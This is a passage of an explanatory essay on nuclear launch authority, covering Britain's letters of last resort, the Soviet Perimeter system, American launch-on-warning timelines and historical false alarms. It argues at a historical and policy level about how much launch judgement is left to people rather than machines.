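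The government says very little about the letters. David Cameron confirmed to Parliament in 2015 that incoming prime ministers write instructions to the submarine commanders, but declined to say more (Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015)). The best-known list of options comes from a "veteran nuclear planner" who spoke to the historian Peter Hennessy. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), which relays the list, the prime minister can tell the commander to place the submarine under American command, sail to Australia, destroy the attacker's capital or use his own judgement. Later accounts, including Il Post's, add an order not to retaliate. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office confirmed that it holds information about the options but refused to release it, citing national security (Pashby (2026), in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds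 about PM’s nuke orders*). Old letters cannot confirm the options either, because the authorities destroy them unopened.

Because the contents of the letters are secret, a prime minister who does not want to retaliate can forbid it without making an enemy less afraid of retaliation. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, expressed such reluctance when he said he would have found it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to use a nuclear weapon, since most of the dead would be innocent civilians (Forces News). Eisenhower hid the existence of the authority as well as its contents, so his instructions could not deter an enemy who did not know of them.

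### How a commander decides that Britain has gone

A submarine on patrol receives messages but avoids sending them, because a transmission could reveal its position. Its commander therefore cannot simply ask whether the government has survived.

The most precise account of the procedure is a 1983 Cabinet Office brief, written when British submarines carried Polaris missiles and summarised in the encyclopaedia article *Letters of last resort*. It describes a second letter, from the head of the fleet, which the commander was to open after an evident nuclear attack on Britain or after four hours without any naval communications. That letter contained the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Published accounts of the current Vanguard submarines do not mention a fleet letter.

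Hennessy wrote that one of the very last tests before opening the sealed letter was whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, had been silent for several days. New Atlas' *The long goodbye* (2026) gives the period as 48 hours, with the regular military channels silent as well. The naval historian James Jinks says the story is true (HotNews.ro's *BBC își închide cel mai vechi serviciu, după aproape un secol*). The check depended on long-wave radio, which carries a long way and reaches a few metres under water. The BBC switched off Radio 4's long-wave service on 27 June 2026. According to Il Post, the Navy has dropped the check and relies on other signals, including satellites.

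Silence on a single channel is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an attack that silences the naval transmitters is 1 in 1,000, and the yearly chance of an innocent four-hour failure is 1 in 100. A commander who hears nothing for four hours should then think a failure ten times as likely as an attack. Suppose he also finds the BBC silent, which would happen by chance in only 1 in 1,000 innocent failures. The yearly chance of both silences having innocent causes is 1 in 100,000, so an attack is now a hundred times as likely as an innocent explanation. But this calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently, and a fault in the submarine's own receiver could silence both.

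In September 2026, a tethered balloon broke up during a trial over Yorkshire while carrying a 1,500-metre aerial for a system called Low Frequency Fall Back. *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the system was Britain's only emergency link for sending retaliation orders to the Trident submarines. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether weather or sabotage was to blame. The loss did not affect the main transmitters. But if an attack destroyed them and the prime minister survived, there would be no back-up for contacting the submarine, and its commander might open the sealed letter while the prime minister who wrote it was still alive and trying to reach him.

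The prime minister who wrote a letter may also have left office long before it is opened. One submarine sailed shortly before Tony Blair became prime minister in 1997 and still carried the letter from his predecessor, John Major, which irritated Blair (Naval Gazing (2026)).

Even an order to retaliate leaves the commander with decisions. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* raises the question of how an isolated submarine would know whom to strike. The commander may also disobey. James Acton, the physicist who wrote the Arms Control Wonk piece, had heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might well use his own judgement even if the letter contained an order to fire. In 2008 the commander of HMS Vanguard told Hennessy without hesitation that he would launch if ordered to. In Byline Times' *I Wouldn’t Want to Press the Nuclear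 Button for Boris Johnson* (2020), one of his predecessors wrote that he would once have been just as certain, but had lost trust in Johnson's government.

Others think a commander should have no such choice. A defender of the present system, quoted in The Ferret's *Trident commanders ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack*, argued that the commander cannot judge the order, so the prime minister alone is responsible. This argument is more convincing when the prime minister is alive and has seen the intelligence. By the time the commander opens the letter, he may know more about the war than the prime minister did when writing it.

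### Which of the two a machine resembles

Eisenhower's instructions left his commanders to decide, during a war, whether the specified conditions applied and how to respond. A prime minister who writes "retaliate" chooses the response in peacetime and leaves the submarine commander to determine whether the time has come. A prime minister who writes "use your own judgement" delegates the choice of response in advance, as Eisenhower did. Only the prime minister knows which instruction the letter contains.

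A machine programmed to retaliate resembles a letter ordering retaliation, because in both cases somebody chooses the response in advance and cannot reconsider it once the attack has killed them. But the machine would also need fixed rules for deciding whether the government has gone and who attacked, which the letter leaves to the commander. The four-hour limit of 1983 could easily be written into a program, and in a fully automatic system four hours of silence could then end in a launch. On a Polaris submarine, reaching the limit only allowed the commander to open another letter, and he could still wait, listen to other channels or decide that something was wrong with his radio.

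Eisenhower's generals could have recognised that an event met the wording of their instructions but not the purpose, which is presumably why he wanted Gates to discuss the "spirit" of the text with them. A fixed program could only apply the wording. Using a computer that weighed the evidence and chose a response would be closer to predelegation, and its owners would need to trust its judgement as much as Eisenhower trusted that of six or seven officers whom he could question in person.

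## Soviet remote launch and the Perimeter system

The Soviet Union worked on replacing both launch crews and political command. Its engineers found a way to launch missiles from silos without the officers on site, and they designed a system, Perimeter, to retaliate after the country's leaders had died. Many people call Perimeter the "Dead Hand", though the name best fits a fully automatic version that, by most accounts, never entered service. In the version that did, officers in a bunker decide whether to launch in the leaders' place, and the crews at the silos are not needed.

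### Launching without the crews

In the 1950s the Soviet Union could not have launched a nuclear weapon quickly, because it stored its warheads away from its missiles and bombers, and separate specialists would have had to bring them out and fit them after an order arrived. In the second half of the 1960s, the specialists began to install warheads on missiles in silos and leave them in the custody of the missile crews, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Launch orders still travelled over the same cables and radios as other military messages.

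The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, then introduced an automated command network called Signal and later upgraded it. Colonel-General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, said in 1992 that a decision took just 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection commissioned by the Pentagon, includes his interview. Andrian Danilevich, a retired general who had helped write the General Staff's secret manual on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that the designers first looked for ways to prevent unauthorised launches, then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. The Americans had the same two problems with their Minuteman missiles.

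The Kazbek system connects the political leadership to the forces. Its portable terminals, the Cheget "nuclear briefcases", belong to the President, the Minister of Defence and the Chief of the General Staff. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of the three. Podvig finds no reliable information about exactly who has to take part, but thinks it almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

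In peacetime, the Soviet equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the command posts to the weapons. A separate launch order might or might not follow.

The designers also made a first strike harder to launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, explains that the system would transmit a launch order only after the early-warning network had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order someone at the central command post to generate the signal by hand. A first strike would therefore have required a few people to act together, rather than one person with a briefcase.

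Some of these barriers were procedural more than physical. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack, despite public beliefs about presidential codes. If so, the General Staff was required to get the leadership's permission but was physically able to order an attack without it.

The missile crews had even less power to prevent a launch. Blair, who had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the equipment, wrote that an emergency order could fire a massive salvo, including mobile missiles carried on trucks, "without any participation by local crews". *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says the same about missiles in silos but not about those on trucks, and somebody would presumably have to drive a mobile launcher out and set it up beforehand.

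Whether Moscow could bypass the crews in an ordinary launch is less clear. Ryabikhin describes sending orders directly to launchers as a feature of the new fifth-generation command network, which Russia planned to start introducing after 2016. This would hardly have been worth announcing if the older network already did it for every missile. The most likely reading is that for most of this period only Perimeter, the emergency system, sent orders directly to launchers, while normal orders went through the crews.

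Russia has also kept its launch crews. Ryabikhin counts almost 6,000 officers on duty at the Rocket Forces' posts, against about 90 in the American launch control centres. The Soviet designers worried that the crews might be dead, whereas McKittrick in *WarGames* worried that they might be unwilling. Remote launch can bypass an unwilling crew as well as a dead one, though, and Blair mentions no equivalent of the American inhibit command.

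### How Perimeter works

Centralised control made a Soviet launch by a rogue officer unlikely, but it also gave an enemy hope of preventing retaliation by killing a few people in Moscow. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, traces Perimeter to the fear of such an attack. Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards were afraid that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on his website. Eisenhower had dealt with the same danger by giving several generals the authority to retaliate. Blair called such arrangements the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry".

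To activate Perimeter in a crisis, the leaders authorise a reserve command post to launch by itself if certain conditions are met, probably at the same time as they issue the preliminary command. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a message containing part of the unlock codes, without which the post cannot act. Podvig notes that the threshold for a preliminary command is "not prohibitively high", because it launches nothing. Leaders might well give this permission on an ambiguous warning, even if they would never order a nuclear strike on that basis.

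Sensors then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Different accounts mention ground shocks, flashes of light, radiation and a jump in air pressure. Other equipment checks whether the post can still reach the supreme commander and the General Staff's central command post. If it can, the launch decision stays with them.

If explosions have occurred and communication links have failed, duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker decide whether to launch. They hold their own launch codes and do not need to hear from anyone else. Hoffman's book describes these officers as the people who kept Perimeter from being fully automatic. Hoffman relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had spent his career on Soviet nuclear command systems and published his own study of them in 2003.

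They launch command rockets rather than firing the nuclear missiles directly. The rockets carry radio transmitters and fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Korobushin said that the rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary missile silos. The Americans had put a similar transmitter on some Minuteman missiles, and Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the United States had done it first.

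Silo-based missiles that receive the broadcast can launch with nobody present. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too, but their crews would have to act on it.

| Step | Who or what acts | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | Political and military leaders | Withhold it |
| Detecting explosions | Sensors | Nothing |
| Testing the links to the leadership | Equipment at the reserve post | Look for another explanation, if the officers have time |
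| Launch order | Duty officers in the bunker | Decline to send it, if Yarynich and Hoffman are right |
| Broadcast | Command rockets | Nothing |
| Launch from silos | Equipment in the silo | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported |

Klare describes Perimeter as alerting launch officers, who may then fire. This is right about the bunker but could mislead readers about the silos, because more detailed accounts say that a handful of officers in one place could launch every surviving silo missile. In a Minuteman squadron, officers in at least two centres normally have to agree to a launch. The Soviet system therefore still requires a human decision, but relies on far fewer people to make it.

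The two technical conditions also overlap, since a single warhead on Moscow would be a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could easily cut the links to the leadership. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single missile or even a single detonation, which they would presumably have taken for an accident. But if the detonation killed them, they could not make that choice. Danilevich said that the seismic readings had to indicate a "massive hit", which would exclude a single detonation if the designers set the threshold high enough. Otherwise the officers would have to work out from inside a sealed bunker whether the country was at war or had suffered an accident.

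### The test of 13 November 1984

On that day American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles, fired 40 minutes apart. The launches looked routine, but according to Blair they were a rehearsal of Perimeter.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted a launch order to a command rocket, a modified SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. As the rocket flew, it relayed the order to an SS-18 intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 then launched from its silo toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

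The test is good evidence that the last part of the chain worked. The Americans saw the missiles fly, and American officials confirmed key details of what the Russians had told Blair. The test is much weaker evidence about the beginning of the chain, because there had been no nuclear explosion for the sensors to detect and the leaders were alive. The operators must have simulated the explosion and the leaders' deaths or left them out. The test could also have gone the same way whether an officer or a circuit was meant to give the final order.

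Blair's description leaves open whether the crew could stop a launch. He called the apparatus "totally automated" apart from a small team who had to "carry out certain mechanical procedures". If the rocket could not launch without one of those procedures, the team could prevent a launch by not carrying it out. Blair describes the team as having no decision to make, whereas Yarynich describes the same number of people but says the officers decide whether to launch.

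### The version without duty officers

The sources describe two ways of removing the officers from the launch decision. One, described in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, was a countdown. The leader would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically if its command post received no order to stop within a set time. A leader who learned that the alarm was false could cancel the countdown. If the leader was dead, retaliation would follow without anyone else having to act.

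The planners saw that they might be unable to stop the countdown. The order to cancel would have to get through during a crisis, perhaps during an attack, when communications were most likely to fail. If a cable broke after a false alarm, the leaders could be alive and know the alarm was false, but be unable to prevent the launch. According to the book, this danger influenced the decision on how to deploy Perimeter, and "by all indications" the countdown version never entered service.

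Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. His director and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry, approved the concept. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and nobody built the trigger.

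Danilevich called an automatic system "a dangerous business because automation is automation" and said it could cause an accidental nuclear war. He also thought it unnecessary, because a country with enough mobile missiles and submarines would always have some weapons left after an attack, and planners believed that a tenth of the original arsenal would do unacceptable damage. Better early warning would also give several leaders time to gather and decide, whereas earlier one or two people would have had a minute or two.

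Gennady Khromov, a veteran of the Soviet strategic programmes, told Podvig in 2002 that the designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig trusts Khromov as a source, and in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) could recall nothing in the Soviet documents that contradicted him. But nobody can test a system like this often enough to establish such a tiny probability. With an automatic trigger, the figure would depend on how well the engineers had anticipated every combination of sensor failure, cable failure and crisis.

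### What the witnesses say

Korobushin told his interviewer in December 1992 that Russia had "a system in place" that would launch all its remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every command centre and every leader were gone. When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he said that the system was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

Nine months later Surikov said that the trigger had never been built, and that Akhromeev had rejected it on the advice of a trusted general. The general was Korobushin, so if Surikov is right, the best witness for the automatic system had advised against it.

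Surikov's account deserves more weight on this point. He had designed the trigger and had little reason to invent a story in which the General Staff rejected his work. He could also name who had approved it and who had not. Danilevich, from a different part of the military, likewise said that the idea had been considered and dropped. But he was not entirely consistent, since earlier in the same interview he described rockets that launched after a massive strike and gave the signal for "automatic use" of the remaining weapons. He may have meant that the nuclear missiles would respond to the rockets automatically. When the interviewer pointed out that someone had to push a button in the American system, Danilevich replied "Yes, that's right" and went back to describing the signal. It is unclear whether he was agreeing about the American system or saying that the Soviet one also required someone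 to push a button.

Korobushin may have been describing a mode that existed in the equipment but nobody had switched on. This would fit most of what he said, and Podvig's reading of Soviet documents that the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode. It does not fit Surikov's statement that the trigger was never realised. It is also unclear how carefully Korobushin chose his words, because the published interview is an English summary, written from notes, of a conversation in Russian that lasted about an hour.

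The later literature is also divided. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that several interviewees thought the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises. They add that the military historian Steven Zaloga and Blair himself accepted that view in the early 2000s. Yarynich and Hoffman hold that the officers in the bunker would have made the final decision, and Podvig agrees that a person would still have had to assess the situation.

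| Witness or author | Is there a fully automatic trigger? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Yes, but switched off outside a crisis | Ran the Rocket Forces' control systems |
| Surikov | No, the General Staff rejected it | Designed the trigger |
| Danilevich | No, too dangerous | Served on the General Staff |
| Blair | Nearly: a small team carries out mechanical steps | Interviews with designers and operators |
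| Yarynich and Hoffman | No, duty officers decide | Yarynich's career in nuclear command; Hoffman's interviews |
| Podvig | No, it never operated in that mode | Soviet documents, interviews and Yarynich's book |

The Soviet Union probably deployed the command rockets and the reserve post but left out the automatic trigger. The evidence for the rockets is strong, because every witness describes them and the Americans watched one fly. The evidence about the trigger is limited to memories and a few documents. Even Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had.

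The officers' freedom to decide matters more than the label "semi-automatic". Officers with orders to launch whenever three lights are on are in much the same position as a Minuteman crew, while officers who may weigh the evidence are closer to Eisenhower's generals. Officers in either position might also refuse for their own reasons. By the time the lights come on, retaliation can no longer protect the country, and an officer who believes that his family is dead may see no point in killing someone else's, or may be all the more willing to do it.

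### Yarynich's argument

Yarynich thought that Perimeter had made nuclear war less likely. A leader who hears that missiles are coming has a few minutes to choose between launching at once and risking the loss of any chance to retaliate. If he trusts Perimeter, he can wait to see whether the missiles are real, because retaliation will follow even if they kill him. Yarynich saw the system as a way to restrain hotheads in Moscow as much as enemies in Washington. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 *Wired* article on Perimeter made this argument widely known.

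The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and a small calculation shows how it works. Let *q* be the probability that the attack is real, and *s* the probability that retaliation still happens if the leader waits. Let *R* be the value that the leader puts on retaliating against a real attack, and *C* the cost of launching in response to a false alarm. By launching at once, the leader gains the retaliation that waiting would have lost, worth *q*(1 − *s*)*R* on average, and risks a needless war, at an average cost of (1 − *q*)*C*. Launching at once therefore looks better only if

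*q* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *s*)*R*).

The more confident a leader is that his forces could retaliate after his death, the stronger the evidence of an attack he needs before he launches. Suppose he thinks a needless war would be ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that his forces could still retaliate after an attack, he will launch once he is about 93 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter and other measures raise that chance to 90 per cent, he has to be 99 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but others would show the same pattern.

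It is harder to establish whether Soviet leaders felt this way, because the former officials disagree about how the forces were meant to fight. Korobushin said that his control systems were built for launching while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the order would take another 13 seconds to arrive and the missiles a minute to get ready, so the first would launch less than three minutes before impact. Leaders working to this timetable would still be under the pressure that Yarynich wanted to relieve. Surikov went further and said that the truly knowledgeable people preferred to strike first, because they did not believe Soviet forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Perimeter had reassured such people too little or not at all.

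Podvig's account is nearly the opposite. He says that around the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union chose a strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating with whatever was left. Military planners assumed that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders could wait for nuclear explosions to prove an attack, and launching on warning was never the main plan. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders already had reasons to be patient before Perimeter existed. Perimeter dealt with a remaining weakness, that an attack could kill everyone entitled to fire the surviving missiles.

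Yarynich's argument is stronger on this second account than on the first, but only in a more modest form. Hardened silos, mobile missiles and submarines had already made it possible for Soviet leaders to wait before launching, and Perimeter would have helped to preserve that ability. There is no known crisis in which a Soviet leader held back because of Perimeter. The false alarm of September 1983 is not an example, because it came more than a year before the 1984 test.

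Perimeter also moves some of the pressure on leaders to an earlier moment. It is useful only if they have given permission before they die, so in a crisis their advisers would urge them to give it early. While the permission lasts, the country faces the combined risk of a nuclear accident, broken communications and a wrong guess in the bunker. A leader who waits because Perimeter is on has exchanged one danger for another, which is probably a good exchange if the officers can use their judgement. It would have been a bad one with the countdown version, since a single broken link could have turned a false alarm into a war.

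### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it, so the machine cannot deter anyone. The same objection applies to Perimeter, as it did to Eisenhower's secret instructions. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's commentary on Thompson's article, takes its title from the film.

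In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed switching on the automatic mode at times of high tension and telling the adversary that they had done so. Podvig thinks this was meant to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support. The Soviet Union did not explain its other arrangements for retaliation to the United States either, and Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed the explanation.

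The objection is sound if Perimeter was meant as a threat, but it doesn't affect Yarynich's argument. In the calculation above, *s* is what the Soviet leader believes about his own forces. A system that no American knows about can still reassure him, provided that he knows about it and trusts it. Secrecy even has some advantages, since an enemy who knew where the bunker and the command rockets were would try to destroy them first.

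Deterrence did not depend on Perimeter. The Soviet Union was known to have thousands of warheads, and its officials at every level said that any nuclear attack would bring a full response. Danilevich admitted that this was partly for show. If the United States had used a single weapon, he said, the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. A publicly announced automatic system would have removed that meeting, and with it the chance to decide that one explosion did not justify a nuclear war. This would have made the threat more believable, which is what attracts the Americans who want a similar system.

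### Perimeter today

Perimeter entered service in 1986, according to a Russian Defence Ministry web page that Ryabikhin cites. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was still on duty. Ryabikhin adds that almost everything else said about the system is rumour, including an unconfirmed report that artificial intelligence software runs its central command complex. That may be true of a later upgrade, but the designers of the 1980s needed only a few sensors and a list of conditions.

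In November 2020 President Putin urged officials to keep improving the nuclear command system "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. He was speaking about the whole system, not just Perimeter. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with President Trump, who said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's taunt revealed nothing about how the equipment works, but it did use Perimeter somewhat as a threat.

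As of February 2025, Podvig thought the basic procedures had probably not changed since Soviet times, because the reasons for them had not changed. In 2026 there is still no public information on how much discretion the officers in the bunker have. It is also unclear how far Russia has got with the fifth-generation network that can send orders directly to the launchers. If that network is in use, Moscow no longer needs command rockets to bypass its missile crews, and could bypass them at any time, even with its leaders alive and all its communication links intact.

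## Launch on warning: when the leader depends on the computer

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. This can leave political leaders very little to decide, even when they are alive, in touch with their forces and fully in charge. The warning officers, the President and the launch crews all stay in place, but the President has only minutes to act on a report from satellites and computers and cannot check it in person.

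The United States keeps this option open under the name "launch under attack". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, describes it as the option to fire land-based missiles after Russia has launched its own but before the Russian missiles destroy their targets. Officials have long been uneasy about relying on it. Under President Carter, the Defense Department supported it as a way to strengthen deterrence. A directive from President Reagan later ruled out relying on it in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. The National Security Archive (2019), which collected the papers on this debate, also quotes the observation that a President could decide in a few minutes, but that policy should not require such a quick decision.

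### Where the thirty minutes go

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis subtracts the time needed to launch the American missiles, which is two minutes from silos and twelve from submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for everything that has to happen before a silo launch, and 18 before a submarine launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), which draws on interviews with former officials, and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) give more detailed timetables.

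| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
| Warning crews give a first assessment | Within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports | Blair |
| Ground radars can pick up the missiles | About 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the President | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| The President decides | 2 to 3 minutes at best | NTI |
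| | 6 minutes or less in some cases | Blair |
| | Under 10 minutes | Knight-Boyle |
| The Pentagon sends the order | 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| | A couple of minutes | Blair |
| Minuteman crews launch | 2 minutes after receiving the order | Knight-Boyle, Lewis |

Estimates of the President's share of the time differ, presumably because analysts allow different amounts of time for the other steps. Blair calculates that up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the President's order, so the last moment for a decision is about 25 minutes after the Russian launch. Radars can confirm the attack about ten minutes after the launch. In the 15 minutes between, officers have to compare the readings, find the President, get him to a bunker or an aircraft, connect his advisers and brief him. He can have more time only if somebody calls him before the radars detect anything.

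A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in 15 minutes. If the launch again takes five minutes, the first assessment three and the briefing half a minute, the President has six and a half minutes to decide, provided he answers the telephone at once. This is close to Blair's figure and the one in Reagan's memoirs, which Knight-Boyle quotes: "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

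Blair reports that in exercises, and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the conference call often failed to reach key advisers in time for them to help. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the President alone on the call with the head of Strategic Command.

The President could also wait. Missile submarines on patrol would survive an attack on the United States and, according to Blair, could wait months for an order. The pressure to decide quickly comes from the silos, which an enemy can target, and from the command posts and communications links that carry the President's orders. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but the military never accepted this in practice. Instead, he said, it built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision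 to launch under attack". Officers call this pressure "jamming" the President. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning, yet Blair found that exercises still included jamming.

Blair's remedy was to scrap both the silo-based missiles and the policy of launch on warning. Yarynich thought that Perimeter eased the same pressure on Soviet leaders to decide quickly. In its defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress called for a study of ways to give the President more time to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who wrote the study, distinguish two fears: that the United States might launch on a false warning, and that it might respond too hastily after an enemy had really used a nuclear weapon. More time would help with both, but only the first depends on whether the computers are right.

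### What the screens showed

From January 1979 to June 1980, American warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, according to a Senate report that a lawyer quoted in the Ninth Circuit case *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985), which draws on the same report, counts 147 Missile Display Conferences and five Threat Assessment Conferences, the next level up, in those 18 months. The officers had never held a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level.

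Real objects set off some of these alarms. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and the computers treated it as a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be on the wrong course. The best-known early case is from October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and its computers reported a large missile attack. The alarm stayed within the military, where officers at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, had reason to doubt it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

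On 9 November 1979, a NORAD technician put on a tape that simulated a mass Soviet attack, and the data went out as if it were live. Campbell describes how NORAD warned command centres across the country, ten fighters took off, and missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher level of alert. Officers dismissed the warning after checking with the warning sites, whose satellites and radars had detected nothing.

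At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from Soviet submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and then intercontinental missiles as well. The duty controller told 116 B-52 crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's command post received the same indications, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. But NORAD, which received satellite data at the same time as Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, had nothing on its screens. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused the false alarm, which recurred three days later. Campbell thinks that if the first alarm had lasted a few minutes longer, someone would have woken the President.

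Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, did get a call in the night. He told Blair that the first report was of 220 missiles and the second of 2,200, and that he was about to call Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. By then he had stopped asking whether the attack was real and was mainly worried about how to persuade a groggy President that it was. Blair dates this to 1979 but blames a defective chip, which caused the June 1980 alarm, so it is unclear which alarm this was.

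In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported one American missile and then four more while Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Klare relates that Petrov waited, then told his superiors he thought it was a computer error. Petrov later explained that five missiles were far too few for a surprise attack, that the system was new, and that the ground radars had detected nothing.

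Petrov had no authority to launch and, unlike a missile crew, was not in a position to refuse to launch. His job was to judge a warning and pass it on. If he had called it genuine, his superiors, the General Staff and the political leaders would still have had to act. On Podvig's account of Soviet strategy, they would have been prepared to wait for explosions before launching. But it was a tense year, and telling them an attack was confirmed would have been especially dangerous. Petrov corrected the mistake when it was easiest to correct, before anyone with authority over the weapons had started to believe it.

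People caught the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983 by comparing the alarm with something outside the faulty part of the system. Using two kinds of sensor makes this comparison routine, but it would not have prevented the alarm of June 1980, because the chip that failed was in the equipment that passed on the sensors' reports. A fault there can replace both sensors' readings with the same false message, even if the sensors are independent.

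The frequency of false alarms is another reason for a President to want the second reading before deciding. Five Threat Assessment Conferences in 18 months is about 3.3 a year. If the yearly chance of a real surprise attack is one in 100, which is a pessimistic guess, an alarm serious enough for such a conference would be false more than 99 per cent of the time. If the radars then agree with the satellites, and we assume that this happens by accident in one false alarm out of 1,000, the chance that the attack is real rises to 75 per cent. That is still below the 93 per cent that the impatient leader in the earlier calculation about Perimeter needed before launching at once. A President who decides in the first ten minutes would not have the radar reading.

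During the Cold War, according to Blair, even very close calls did not reach the President. This has changed as more countries test missiles. Strategic Command now tries to start early, sometimes activating the procedure before a suspect missile has left the ground, and on several occasions presidents have heard about a possible attack while the warning was still ambiguous. Calling early gives the President more time, but he also hears alarms that a duty officer would once have dismissed.

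Alarms can take a long time to cancel. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and sent the state's residents a warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones (Knight-Boyle), longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile. The military had detected no launch and could say so. It would have been harder to be sure during a crisis, because an enemy might have tampered with the sensors.

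### York's prediction

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research, argued in his 1970 book *Race to Oblivion* that short warning times were shifting the power to decide whether a nuclear war had begun from statesmen to lower-level officers and technicians, and would eventually shift it to machines. When bombers needed hours to arrive, a President had time to consult and think. Once missiles cut this to minutes, only the people who ran the warning system would have time to judge the evidence. If the time got shorter still, or the data more complicated, they would have to leave the judgement to a computer.

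The first part of this had already happened when York wrote. Eisenhower had given air-defence commanders advance authority because a bomber attack might not leave time to call the White House. Campbell thought that by 1985 the rest was well under way. He compared the President to the head of a company that owns a nuclear power station, who is in charge on ordinary days but does what the technicians tell him in a meltdown. Campbell believed the real decision now belonged to an unelected duty officer who depended on computer data.

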